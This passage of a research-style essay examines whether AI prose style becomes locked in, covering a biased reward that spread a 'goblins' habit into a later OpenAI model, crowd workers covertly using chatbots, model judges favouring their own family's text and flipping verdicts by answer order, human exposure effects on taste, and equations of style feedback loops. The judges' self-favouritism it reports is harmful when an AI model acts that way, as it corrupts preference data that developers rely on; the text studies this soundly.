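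OpenAI's figures are good evidence that the reward was biased and that the habit spread beyond Nerdy. How much the reused answers contributed is less certain. OpenAI found the words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data but does not describe training a comparison model without them, and the biased reward may also have influenced GPT-5.5.

The habit of mentioning goblins passed from a reward to a model's answers, and from those answers to the next model's training examples, all inside one company. This loop did not require any change in human taste or language. A reward that slightly favoured a less conspicuous word, such as "crucial", could sustain the same kind of loop for much longer.

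### Raters who use models

People who supply training data may also use a model to do the work. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, an early study of this problem, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in June 2023 to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a detector on human summaries from before ChatGPT and on summaries by ChatGPT. It classified 33 to 46 per cent of the new summaries as AI-written, depending on the confidence threshold. The sample was only 46 summaries, but keystroke records gave the result some support. They showed that five summaries contained no pasted text, and the detector classified all five as human.

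A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task with 168 workers on Prolific, a platform for research studies, and estimated that about a third had used a model. In a second round with 720 workers, the estimate was 28 per cent for those who had no restrictions and 16 per cent for those who were asked directly not to use AI and saw the abstract as an image, which they couldn't copy. The AI-written summaries resembled one another more than the human ones did but kept more of the essential keywords, so an employer who checked only for quality might prefer them.

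Newer estimates of how many online survey participants use AI vary widely. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who copied questions and pasted in outside text, who pasted an answer to every open question, or who admitted to using a model. They flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk. About 40 per cent of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together. Xu and Malkin flagged nobody in another Prolific group, which they had asked not to use AI.

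Some AI-written answers end up in research data. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from online workers, 44 had noticed AI-written answers, and six of those had kept some in their data without any special treatment. For 38 of the 100, one purpose of the data was to train machine learning models, though the survey doesn't show how many of the six were among them.

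The workers in these studies were answering researchers, whereas the contractors in Cox (2026), *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a report for 404 Media, were helping to train ChatGPT. Cox spoke to three of them and obtained internal documents. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one of the three admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. The rules for reviewers, who check other contractors' work, forbid even Grammarly and translation tools. Reviewers look for repetitive words, heavy use of em dashes and suspiciously fast work, and they must not tell contractors what made them suspicious. Mercor, a company that hires such contractors, told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. These accounts show that some contractors use AI and that companies try to stop them, but not how common this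 is.

Evidence is weakest for comparing replies, the work that matters most to preference training. All the estimates for online workers concern written answers, but a rater who only picks the better of two replies produces no text to inspect. If that rater asks a chatbot which reply to pick, the data the developer buys as human preferences will contain a model's judgment.

### Model judges and familiar text

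Developers also use model judges openly and on a large scale. For example, GPT-4.1 judged 125,000 of the preference pairs for OLMo 3. One known problem is that such judges tend to favour their own text, which is called self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka and Takahashi (2024) found this bias in GPT-4. Compared with human raters, model judges gave higher scores to text they could easily predict, even when they had not written it. Wataoka and Takahashi conclude that self-preference is a preference for familiar text, which would make it the counterpart of typicality bias in human raters.

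This bias could favour AI writing over human writing in general. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares human and model ratings of stories on 11 aspects of creativity. Human readers rated the human and AI stories similarly in quality, and rated the AI stories clearly higher on only two aspects. The model judge systematically favoured the AI stories, and its scores differed significantly from the human readers' scores on all 11.

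A judge may also favour a related model's answers because they are better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) separated favouritism from answer quality using 9,312 judgments by four families of open models. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 16 percentage points more support than it gave the other families' answers, but Qwen's answers were also the strongest overall. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared different judges' ratings of the same answers. Qwen's answers got 62.0 per cent support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4 per cent from the other three. By this measure, all four families showed some favouritism, from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

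On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token of an answer from their own model family as to a token from another family. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for predictability, the measured family effect shrank by 61 per cent, though they do not claim that predictability caused that part of the effect. A larger problem was that the judges changed their verdict in 55 per cent of comparisons when the same two answers appeared in the opposite order.

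### Does post-training change a judge's taste?

All this evidence comes from finished models. If post-training also increased a model's preference for predictable text, each new generation of judges could reward AI style more strongly than the last. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this with OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two open model families with a public version from every stage of training. Each version wrote very short stories for ten prompts. The researchers then used a base model from the other family to calculate each story's surprisal, the average negative log probability of its tokens, which is lower for more predictable text. Post-training reduced surprisal by 7 to 9 per cent for OLMo-2's stories and by 24 to 25 per cent for Zephyr's.

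Each version also served as a judge of 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which story was better, showed each pair in both orders, and recorded the probability that the judge gave to each answer. They then fitted this equation:

P(judge picks x) = a + b × (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c × (difference in log length)

A negative b means the judge prefers the more predictable story. If taste changed along with writing, b should become more negative at each stage.

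| Judge | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After checkable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | −0.057 | −0.048 | −0.064 | −0.069 |
| Zephyr | +0.024 | +0.023 | +0.076 | no such stage |

OLMo-2's judges hardly changed, and Zephyr's became less likely to pick the more predictable story. By the best estimates, no trained judge became even one percentage point more likely to pick it.

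Ten prompts give imprecise estimates, so Nik Khah and Bahreini also calculated how large a shift their data could have missed. The upper bound, at 95 per cent confidence, is 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for pairs that differ widely in predictability. Even a 2.7-point shift could matter, because preference training with β at 0.1 on choices that split 52.7 to 47.3 would almost triple the odds of the favoured version. The study makes a large change in taste unlikely for these models, but it can't exclude a smaller one that training would amplify.

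Both model families have only 7 billion parameters, and a much larger judge might behave differently. The test also covers only very short stories. Each pair compared stories from two training stages, so a preference for less predictable writing would look the same as a preference for writing from later stages. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make better pairs from a single model, but many of the less predictable stories contradicted themselves, which would have given a judge good reason to reject them. Their result does not conflict with the favouritism that Awuni and colleagues found, because no judge in the main test judged stories from its own family.

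Post-training did change the judges in other ways. When comparing stories for creativity, trained judges gave more weight to length than their base models had. They also failed a basic check that paired a story with a copy of itself in which the words were randomly reordered. The fine-tuned version of Zephyr chose the scrambled copy 87 per cent of the time. A developer who used such a judge to reward creativity would get confident but useless preference data.

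Even a judge with fixed preferences could help preserve a style. If readers grew tired of a phrase that GPT-4.1 favoured, GPT-4.1 would keep choosing it until the developer changed the instructions or the judge. A fixed preference for predictable text could also favour AI style more strongly over time, because a new judge pretrained on more AI prose would predict it more easily. Both effects are inferences, since these four studies measured judges' choices and did not train new models on them.

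## Whether people exposed to AI text come to prefer it

A model judge keeps its preferences until a developer changes it, but human raters meet AI text in the rest of their lives, and their taste could move. Lock-in through acclimated raters depends on their taste moving towards AI style. It is easy to confuse three claims here:

1. People like AI text.
2. Exposure to AI text makes people use its words.
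3. Exposure to AI text makes people prefer it.

Acclimation means coming to prefer AI text through exposure to it, and neither liking the style nor using its words implies that this has happened. A reader may have liked tidy, explicit prose long before ChatGPT. A speaker may pick up a chatbot's word, as people pick up office jargon, without thinking it better than the old one.

The synonym experiment by Yakura and colleagues supports the second claim, at least over a few minutes. It is also relevant to the third, because in 63 per cent of cases participants said they would rather use the chatbot's word. But they were choosing words for their own use, whereas a rater judges a finished text, perhaps months after first seeing the style.

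### What repetition does to liking

The mere exposure effect is the tendency to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (1968) proposed that repetition alone is enough to improve a person's attitude to something. As part of the evidence, Zajonc asked 100 students which word in each of 154 pairs of opposites had the more favourable meaning. In 126 of the pairs, the favoured word was also the more common one in print. This is weak evidence by itself, since people may write more about good things than bad ones, so Zajonc also cited experiments that varied how often people saw nonsense words and symbols.

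Those experiments repeated the same items, but a rater rarely sees the same answer twice. For people to acclimate to a style, their liking must spread from texts they have read to new texts of the same kind. Gordon and Holyoak (1983), in *Implicit Learning and Generalization of the "Mere Exposure" Effect*, showed that this can happen with strings of letters. They built strings such as XXRR and VVTRXR from a hidden set of rules and had 36 people look at 16 of them several times. The participants then rated new strings from 1 to 7, before being told that there were rules. New strings that followed the rules averaged 4.29, and strings that broke them averaged 3.89. Among 22 people who had seen no strings beforehand, the averages were 3.54 and 3.67, so the rule-following strings were no more attractive to begin with. A few minutes of looking therefore shifted ratings by about half a point in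 favor of strings that followed the rules. Unlike these strings, however, prose has meaning, and readers care about more than its pattern.

The usual explanation is that people process familiar things with less effort and interpret the ease as liking. *When twice is better than once* describes this account and reports that liking rose when other items came between two showings of the same item, but not when the showings were consecutive. One possible reason is that people aren't surprised to find something easy to process when they have just seen it, so they don't interpret the ease as liking. By the same reasoning, a reader who recognises a phrase as typical of ChatGPT might discount its familiarity, though the experiments did not test this.

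Things that are easy to process can also be popular even if exposure doesn't change how much people like them. In one experiment in *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, 24 participants rated portraits twice. They preferred easily processed portraits to more demanding ones both times, and their liking did not detectably change. If AI prose is easy to read, it could stay popular for years without exposure making people like it more.

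People also judge whole sentences more favourably after hearing or reading them many times, as Brown, Fanselow and colleagues (2021) note in *Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction*. But the gain can disappear quickly. Do and Kaiser (2017) tested a type of question that English speakers normally reject, such as "Who did she hear the rumour that he met?" A similar question beforehand raised the ratings when one sentence separated the two. They found no improvement when five sentences did, and an effect that brief would hardly affect the text in a training set.

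Other research predicts that people will tire of a style. *Headlines win elections* reports that about ten exposures to something tend to reliably make people like it more (the mere exposure effect), but that the effect can reverse for some kinds of material, especially after 30 or more. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* describes a two-factor model in which people first like something more as they get used to it, then grow bored. They may tire of simple things sooner because they learn them faster. A heavy chatbot user could easily see the same stock opening 30 times in a week. A whole register might keep its appeal much longer because the words change each time.

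Exposure may also fail to make people like things they disliked from the start. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, had people smell the same odours in several sessions. Neutral and mildly pleasant odours became more pleasant, while unpleasant ones became more familiar but no more pleasant. If the same is true of words, someone who dislikes "nuanced" won't come to like it by reading it more often. Juzek and Ward's raters slightly favoured AI-typical wording overall, but they already tended to reject versions containing that word.

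Exposure might therefore make people fonder of features they don't notice, such as a sentence rhythm, but not of the notorious ones, which they might even come to like less. This is a guess, because letter strings and smells are very different from prose.

### What readers prefer now

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports that trained and untrained readers differed sharply in their choices between human and AI passages. Three commercial models and writers with graduate degrees in creative writing each produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. For 30 of these authors, the researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT on the author's complete works. Twenty-eight trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The table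 gives the share of comparisons in which they chose the AI passage.

| Readers and question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers: better writing | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better writing | 57% | 70% |

The percentages for prompted AI are calculated from the paper's odds ratios, which can exaggerate the preference for human text. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, so it is the square of the ordinary odds. The trained writers' ratio for writing quality was 0.13, which means they preferred the human passage by a little under three to one, although the paper describes the ratios as six- to eight-fold preferences for human text.

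The trained writers didn't know which passages were AI-written, so their change of mind after fine-tuning suggests that they had objected to AI's habits more than to its origin. The detector Pangram flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages and 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Among prompted passages, trained writers were much less likely to choose those with high detector scores, but general readers were not. Measured features of style, mainly the density of clichés, explained only about a sixth of this link. Fine-tuning also brought the passages closer to the target author's style, so the removal of AI habits can't fully explain the change.

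The trained writers had written the human passages, though none judged their own, and they may share standards from similar courses. The general readers barely agreed with one another about quality, with an agreement score of 0.08 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) also finds that different groups of readers give weight to different features when judging stories. A company that replaced one group of raters with another could therefore get different preference data even if no one's taste had changed.

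Experts sometimes rate AI-edited text above the human original. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had GPT-3.5 improve paragraphs from computational linguistics papers published in 2022. Twenty researchers in the field compared 200 pairs, with two people judging each pair. They rated the GPT-3.5 versions clearer (by 0.38 standard deviations) and more exciting (by 0.26). They also rated them slightly more authentic (by 0.12) and more trustworthy (by 0.10), though the difference in trustworthiness could be due to chance.

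Miletić and Falk then interviewed five of the researchers, who were generally negative about AI writing. People may dislike the idea of AI writing and still choose it in a blind comparison, so opinion surveys poorly predict what raters will pick. The mismatch is only suggestive, however, because five people's attitudes need not match the average choices of twenty. Many of the instructions to GPT-3.5 also asked for clearer or more readable text, so choosing the result does not necessarily mean preferring its style.

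Writers can like AI text even when they know AI wrote it. In Röttger and colleagues' study of political paragraphs, writers preferred the AI version to their own in 2,835 of 4,503 cases. They had already written their own paragraph, so choosing the AI version saved them no work. About half of those who preferred it said it expressed their opinion better. Writers could also edit the AI version, so it is a less pure sample of AI style.

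None of these results can show whether exposure to AI text has made people like it more, because the researchers measured preferences only once, after chatbots had become common. General readers chose prompted AI prose 57 per cent of the time in 2025. The same people might have chosen it 50 per cent of the time in 2021, in which case they have come to like it more, or 65 per cent, in which case they have begun to tire of it.

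### Signs of change over time

People who like AI writing probably use AI more, so comparing heavy and light users wouldn't by itself show whether exposure changes their preferences. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* found that participants who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly were more tolerant of writers who disclosed using it. Experience with AI could have made them more tolerant, or their tolerance could have led them to gain that experience. Participants also knew that AI had contributed, so the result may reflect their views on AI use more than their taste in prose.

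Votes on the same models at different dates are more informative. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. All the votes concerned models whose versions did not change. Voters could pick a winner, declare a tie or say that both answers were bad. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17 per cent over the period, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. It also rose among returning voters, so new arrivals can't be the whole explanation. Harder questions don't seem to explain the rise either, since it was nearly as large after adjustment for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts.

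The rise in rejections is the opposite of what one would expect if people simply grew fonder of chatbot prose the more they read, but the voters may have become stricter about accuracy rather than style. Higher standards also would not necessarily correct the style. When people picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start. Preference data that record only the better of two answers would miss the growing dissatisfaction, and if both answers are full of AI-typical words, the winner will be too.

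Voters' taste in style may have changed even though their choice of winners stayed steady. If the stronger model's answers had more of the style in some pairs and less in others, the effects of a change in taste could cancel out. Chen and colleagues could not check this because the log identifies returning voters but doesn't contain the text of the answers.

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, the French government's arena. Their data had the opposite gap, with the text of the answers but no way to identify voters. They compared the formatting, length and language of the two answers in each vote, adjusting for which models had written them. An answer's odds of winning were 11 per cent higher when it had one standard deviation more bold text than its rival, and 17 per cent higher when its vocabulary was one standard deviation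 more varied. They pooled all the votes since the arena's launch in October 2024 and did not estimate a trend.

Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. An increase of one standard deviation in its use was associated with 16 per cent higher odds of winning the vote after a single question, but only 3 per cent higher odds after two or more. Its appeal may wear off with repetition, but users choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who continue may differ from those who vote after one question.

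An earlier analysis of Chatbot Arena, *VibeCheck* (2024), found that voters liked emphasis, markdown and humour. Comparing this with the French result would not show a trend, because the two differ in language, models and method. A better analysis would use data from a single arena that includes the texts and voter identifiers, and test whether the same voters' preferences for particular features change from one half-year to the next.

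The closest experiment varied a chatbot's manner. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to produce versions ranging from warm and personal to cold and formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each and had them talk with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

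After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones. Participants found the two about equally helpful throughout. The gain for the cold versions looks like an effect of mere exposure, and the loss for the warm ones looks like boredom, though people may also have stopped noticing their chatbot's manner.

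Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences like those used in training overestimate how much people will like a warm style in the long run. This suggests that a style people like at first won't necessarily become more appealing with use. But each participant rated only one version, so nobody chose between two styles, and warmth is different from vocabulary or sentence patterns.

### Changing what people say they prefer

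A rater's recorded choices can change even if the rater's taste doesn't. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) set out to change people's choices to fit the formula a training algorithm assumes. Participants learned a simple driving game, including how many points each move, coin and destination was worth. They then chose between pairs of short recorded drives.

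Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted some participants to judge a drive by the points it had collected and others by how close its moves came to the best possible ones. These rules can conflict, because a driver who stops for coins may be ahead on points even if another who heads straight for the destination has made better decisions. Showing participants the relevant number beside each drive, or teaching them to calculate it, moved their choices significantly towards the intended rule, whichever rule that was. Rewording the question had a significant effect only in some cases. When participants learned a rule in one game and then judged another, the points rule carried over but the best-moves rule didn't. The researchers suspect that the best-moves rule was too tiring to apply.

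This is poor evidence for acclimation. The researchers taught the rules openly and kept the value of every outcome fixed, whereas acclimation would be an unplanned change in what people value. They also point out that most preference training for language models concerns single answers, where their rules differ little.

The experiment does matter for interpreting preference data, which show what raters chose but not why. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people overrode their own judgment when they believed their answers would shape an AI system. If raters chose AI-typical wording more often in 2026 than in 2022, they could have grown used to it, been given new instructions, or formed a firmer idea of how a chatbot should sound.

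### A direct test

No published study appears to have measured whether exposure to AI style changes people's preference for it. A study that did so could work as follows:

1. Participants choose between pairs of texts without knowing the sources, and report how much they already use chatbots.
2. The researchers randomly assign them to several weeks of reading, such as a daily news digest. One group gets it in AI style and the other in human style, with the same facts and about the same length.
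3. Both groups then choose between new pairs of texts on other subjects. The texts in each pair have the same content and are equally good, but only one is in AI style.
4. They make similar choices a month later, which would show whether any change lasts.

The result is a simple difference:

acclimation = share of AI-style choices after AI reading − share of AI-style choices after human reading

A positive number means exposure made people like the style more, and a negative number means it made them like it less. Chen and colleagues propose a similar experiment on quality, in which people use stronger or weaker models and then rate the same saved answers. They would ask participants which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. Both questions would be useful here too.

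Both groups see the same pairs, so a small difference in quality between the texts should affect both and largely cancel out when the groups are compared. The texts should still be equally good, because weeks of reading polished prose might make people quicker to notice a real flaw, which could look like a change of taste. But when trained writers and general readers disagree, it is hard to say who should judge whether two texts are equally good. Changing one feature at a time in otherwise identical texts would partly solve this, for example by replacing "show" with "underscore" or adding an unneeded "not X but Y". It would also show whether people come to like inconspicuous features while turning against notorious ones.

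The study would have to be large enough to detect a small difference, because preference training can amplify a lean of two or three percentage points. Detecting a difference of 2.5 points between the groups, with the usual 80 per cent chance of success, would take about 400 people in each. This assumes that each participant judges 40 pairs and that people's underlying rates of choosing AI style have a standard deviation of 10 points. A study of this size is feasible, since Kirk and colleagues kept 89 per cent of their 2,028 participants for the full four weeks.

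A harder problem is that both groups would keep reading AI text at work and online. That would shrink the difference in exposure between them, and finding no difference in preference could mean either that exposure has no effect or that everyone was already used to AI text. Recruiting people who have read little AI text would help, though they may differ from the people who rate answers for AI companies.

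A cheaper way to test whether tastes have changed would be to have new raters judge pairs of answers that people compared before ChatGPT's release. The new raters would need to be as similar as possible to the original ones and follow the same instructions. If they chose the more AI-like answers more often, tastes would probably have changed, though the comparison could not show that exposure to AI text was the reason.

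## Mathematical models of when a style locks in

No published study appears to have followed a style through several generations of language models and their users. Researchers instead use mathematical models, which reduce people and chatbots to a few equations, to work out where the feedback loop might end. These models can show which assumptions lead to lock-in, and therefore which facts are worth measuring, but they can't show that AI style is locking in.

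### Writers and a chatbot that adapt to each other

Thejaswi and colleagues represent a style as a set of probabilities over linguistic features, such as word choices, sentence constructions and connectives. They use probabilities because people write differently for different readers, and a model's output varies with the request. In the simplest case there are only two options, such as "show" and "underscore", and the style is a single number, the share of the time that a writer picks "underscore".

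Each author has a current style p, a preferred style r that never changes, and a conformity λ (lambda) between 0 and 1. In every round the author moves part of the way towards a mixture of the preferred style and the model's style, q:

new p = (1 − α) × p + α × [(1 − λ) × r + λ × q]

The rate α sets how fast the author adapts, and λ sets the destination. An author with λ at 0 returns to the preferred style, and one with λ at 1 ends up copying the model. The model can also learn from the authors:

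new q = β × q + (1 − β) × (average of the authors' new styles)

In this equation, the model keeps a share β of its old style at each update. This β is unrelated to the penalty in preference training. The average can weight some authors more than others.

### Fixed, retrained and personalised models

Thejaswi and colleagues compare three arrangements. In the first, all writers use one model whose style never changes. In the second, they all use one model that the developer keeps retraining on their text. In the third, each writer has a personalised model that learns partly from that writer and partly from everyone. The researchers prove that each arrangement settles into an equilibrium, a state in which further rounds change nothing.

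With a fixed model, each author's style ends at (1 − λ) × r + λ × q₀, where q₀ is the model's style. With a retrained model, the model's final style replaces q₀ in the formula. If all authors have equal weight and equal conformity, that final style is the average of their preferred styles.

Suppose one author prefers "underscore" 10 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, and both have a conformity of 0.5. The table shows how often each ends up using the word. In the last row, each personalised model takes two thirds of its new material from its own author.

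| Arrangement | Final style of the model | First author | Second author | Gap between authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | none | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| Fixed model that starts at 80% | 80% | 45% | 65% | 20 points |
| Retrained model | 30% | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Personalised models | 20% and 40% | 15% | 45% | 30 points |

Retraining moves the norm from 80 per cent to 30 but leaves the gap between the two authors at 20 points, because both move halfway towards a shared point, which halves the gap wherever that point is. Homogenisation therefore doesn't require a feedback loop, and a model that is never retrained can produce just as much of it.

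The gaps match exactly only if the authors have the same conformity. If conformity varies, the retrained model ends closer to the preferences of the authors who conform least, because their text reflects those preferences more. If the first author's conformity were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the model would settle at 43 per cent, close to what the second author prefers.

Thejaswi and colleagues also simulated 100 authors with random preferences and random conformity over ten features. The retrained model left less variety than the fixed one, and personalised models left the most. They measured variety by the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between authors, which is zero when two styles are identical. This started at about 0.175 and ended at 0.057 when personalised models learned only from the whole population, but at 0.171 when each learned only from its own author. Variety also fell below its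 final level within about five rounds and then partly recovered, so an early measurement could exaggerate the long-run loss. They chose the simulation's settings to compare the arrangements and did not fit them to real writers.

### The price of monoculture

People may conform because it pays. In a further step, Thejaswi and colleagues let each author choose a level of conformity, using a model with a fixed style. An author gains from writing close to the model's norm (with strength b), loses from departing from the preferred style (c), and gains from being different from other authors (θ, theta). If all authors are alike in these respects, each does best to choose

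λ = (b − θ) / (b − θ + c)

whereas the group as a whole would do best with

λ = (b − 2θ) / (b − 2θ + c)

and with no conformity at all where the top line is negative. The difference arises because an author who moves towards the norm also makes everyone else less distinctive, and has no reason to count that loss. Refusing to conform is no protection, since a holdout still loses contrast as the others become more alike.

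The price of monoculture is the variety at the level of conformity best for the group, divided by the variety that individual choices produce. With b at 3 and both c and θ at 1, authors choose a conformity of 2/3, when 1/2 would be best for the group. They therefore keep a third of their difference from the norm instead of half. Variety depends on the square of that share, so the ratio is (1/2)² / (1/3)², or 2.25. If nobody values being different, the ratio is 1 and conformity is harmless standardisation. The ratio can grow without limit as θ becomes large relative to c.

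These results depend on convenient assumptions, including that no two authors differ from the norm in similar ways. When two authors share quirks, one who conforms can make the other more distinctive. The calculation also counts only authors. Thejaswi and colleagues point out that including readers would make the loss larger if they enjoy variety and smaller if they prefer uniform prose.

In this model, a style can persist even if nobody's taste has changed and all authors would be better off with less of it. Changing the rewards would be enough to weaken it. If reviewers stopped favouring polished prose, b would fall and authors would conform less, whatever they had done before.

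### Why a starting quirk fades

The retrained model's final style depends on the authors' preferences, conformity and weights, but not on how the model started. In the worked example, it ends at 30 per cent whether it began at 80 or 5 per cent. Its early quirks disappear because in every round the authors put some of their own preference into the text, and the model learns from it. There are two exceptions. A model that is never updated keeps its style, and if every author conforms completely, none of their preference enters the text, so the final style depends on the starting styles.

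A quirk that is not locked in can still take a long time to fade. Suppose authors move a fifth of the way to their destination in each round and the model keeps 90 per cent of its old style. If the authors begin at their preferred styles and the model at 80 per cent, the model takes 11 rounds to fall halfway to 30 per cent and about 50 to come within five points of it. If each round were a yearly generation of models, 50 rounds would be longer than many careers.

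The result also assumes that training copies the authors' average style faithfully. Preference training doesn't, since it can turn a slight lean among raters into a strong habit. Suppose each round of training aims ten points above the authors' average. The final style of the model is then

average preference + bias / (1 − λ)

which is 30 + 10/0.5, or 50 per cent. The authors' conformity has doubled the effect of the bias. But this is still not lock-in, because the model would drift back to 30 per cent if the developer removed the bias. Someone who merely saw the style persist for years could not tell the two situations apart.

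### When preferences move

Lock-in requires that the preferences themselves move. A small extension shows how much this matters. It is only an illustration and does not come from the paper by Thejaswi and colleagues. Let r now stand for people's average preference, and let it move towards the model's style at rate k while the model moves towards it at rate s:

new r = r + k × (q − r)

new q = q + s × (r − q)

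Say the model starts at 80 per cent and people at 30, with s at 0.25 and k at 0.05. In the first round the model drops to 67.5 per cent and people's preference rises to 32.5. The gap keeps shrinking until both reach the same value:

final style = (k × q₀ + s × r₀) / (k + s)

| Rate at which preferences move (k) | Final style |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 0.05 | 38% |
| 0.25 | 55% |
| −0.05 | 17.5% |

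If people's preferences don't change, the quirk disappears. If their preferences change as fast as the model does, half of the quirk becomes permanent, and people are content with it because their taste has shifted partway toward the model's style. If exposure puts people off, as in the last row, the style ends below the level they originally wanted.

Suppose people's taste moves toward the model's style at rate k, and retraining moves the model toward people's taste at rate s. The share of a stylistic quirk that survives is then k / (k + s), so the outcome depends on the ratio of the two rates. Frequent retraining on fresh preferences reduces lock-in because the model reaches people's taste before that taste has moved far. No one has measured k for AI style, and even its sign is uncertain.

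These equations also produce lock-in only because nothing in them pulls people back to their original taste. If reading older books moved preferences just 1 per cent of the way back to 30 per cent in each round, they would always return to 30 per cent eventually. With k at 0.05, however, the remaining excess would take about 80 rounds to halve, so a weak pull can prevent permanent lock-in and still leave a style in place for a lifetime.

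### When the favourite takes over

In the simple equations the model moves towards people's average taste. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let users select instead. In each round the model offers several outputs, users tend to pick the one that best matches their current preference, and the developer trains the next version on the picks. Users' preferences then drift towards the new version's output. A parameter τ (tau) sets how strongly users favour a better match:

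chance of picking x ∝ exp(τ × match between x and the preference)

An output that users favour even slightly gains a little in every round of training, and it can crowd out the rest if the developer trains only on outputs that users select. Wei and colleagues prove that any output can become the only one the model produces, with users' preferences fixed on it. They call this winner lock-in, and the starting point determines which output wins. In one of their examples, a platform offers formal, casual, poetic, technical and humorous writing. If most users begin by preferring casual text, poetic and technical writing disappear. If the developer instead mixes enough fixed reference data into every round, the system has only one possible end state, wherever it starts.

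The proofs cover a narrower range of cases than this summary suggests. When styles have nothing in common, a style is guaranteed to lock in only if it already makes up more than seven eighths of the output and users already strongly prefer it. The guarantee for reference data is far stricter. At τ = 5, the value Wei and colleagues use in their experiments, it holds only if users' picks make up no more than about one part in ten billion of the training data. They describe these limits as worst cases, and in their experiments an image model remained balanced when picks made up a tenth of its training data.

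They also tested the small language model GPT-2 on news text, with simulated users who began by preferring a single topic. When that topic was sports, sports stories made up over 90 per cent of the output by the tenth round. Science and technology took over in the same way when users began by preferring it. But the users' preferences moved only 1 per cent of the way towards the model's output in each round, and a fixed preference for sports would also have filled the output with sports. In the image experiments, preferences that moved faster delayed the takeover, because users became less choosy as their taste followed output that was still varied. These tests therefore show the effect of selection much more clearly than the effect of changing taste.

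The simulated users also had very strong preferences. Offered a sports story and one on another topic, they would pick sports about 99 per cent of the time, whereas the raters in Juzek and Ward's experiment picked the version with more AI-typical words 52.4 per cent of the time. A preference that small raises the odds of the favoured form by about 10 per cent per round, even if users choose from a very large number of candidates. The form would need about 46 rounds to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of the output. Preference training amplifies a preference more strongly than retraining on users' picks does, and with a penalty weight of 0.1 it could produce the same rise in five rounds. How developers use people's choices may therefore matter as much as how strong people's preferences are.

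### Beliefs that people count twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar loop for beliefs, in which the same evidence can be counted twice. Suppose someone reads 22 degrees on a thermometer and tells a chatbot. The chatbot learns from the message and later says that the temperature is 22 degrees. A user who treats this as a second measurement becomes more certain without having learned anything, and the chatbot then learns from that user's greater certainty.

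In their formal model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number:

1. Each person takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement.
2. Each person combines all their own measurements so far with the AI's latest estimate, and reports the result to the AI.
3. The AI combines the reports and sends its new estimate to everyone.

Everyone gives more weight to an estimate that comes with more certainty, but multiplies that weight by a trust parameter. A trust of 1 means treating the other side's estimate as equal to one's own, and 0.1 means discounting it tenfold. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group settles on a false value if

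(N − 1) × (AI's trust in each person) × (each person's trust in the AI) > 1

The left side is how much certainty returns to the AI for each unit it sends out. If more than one unit returns, certainty multiplies with every cycle, while new measurements add to it only at a steady pace. Errors in the early measurements then outweigh everything people observe later. If less than one unit returns, the returned certainty fades and the group finds the right answer. In simulations with the left side at 1.1, all 15 runs settled on a false value. At 0.9, the runs moved towards the true value.

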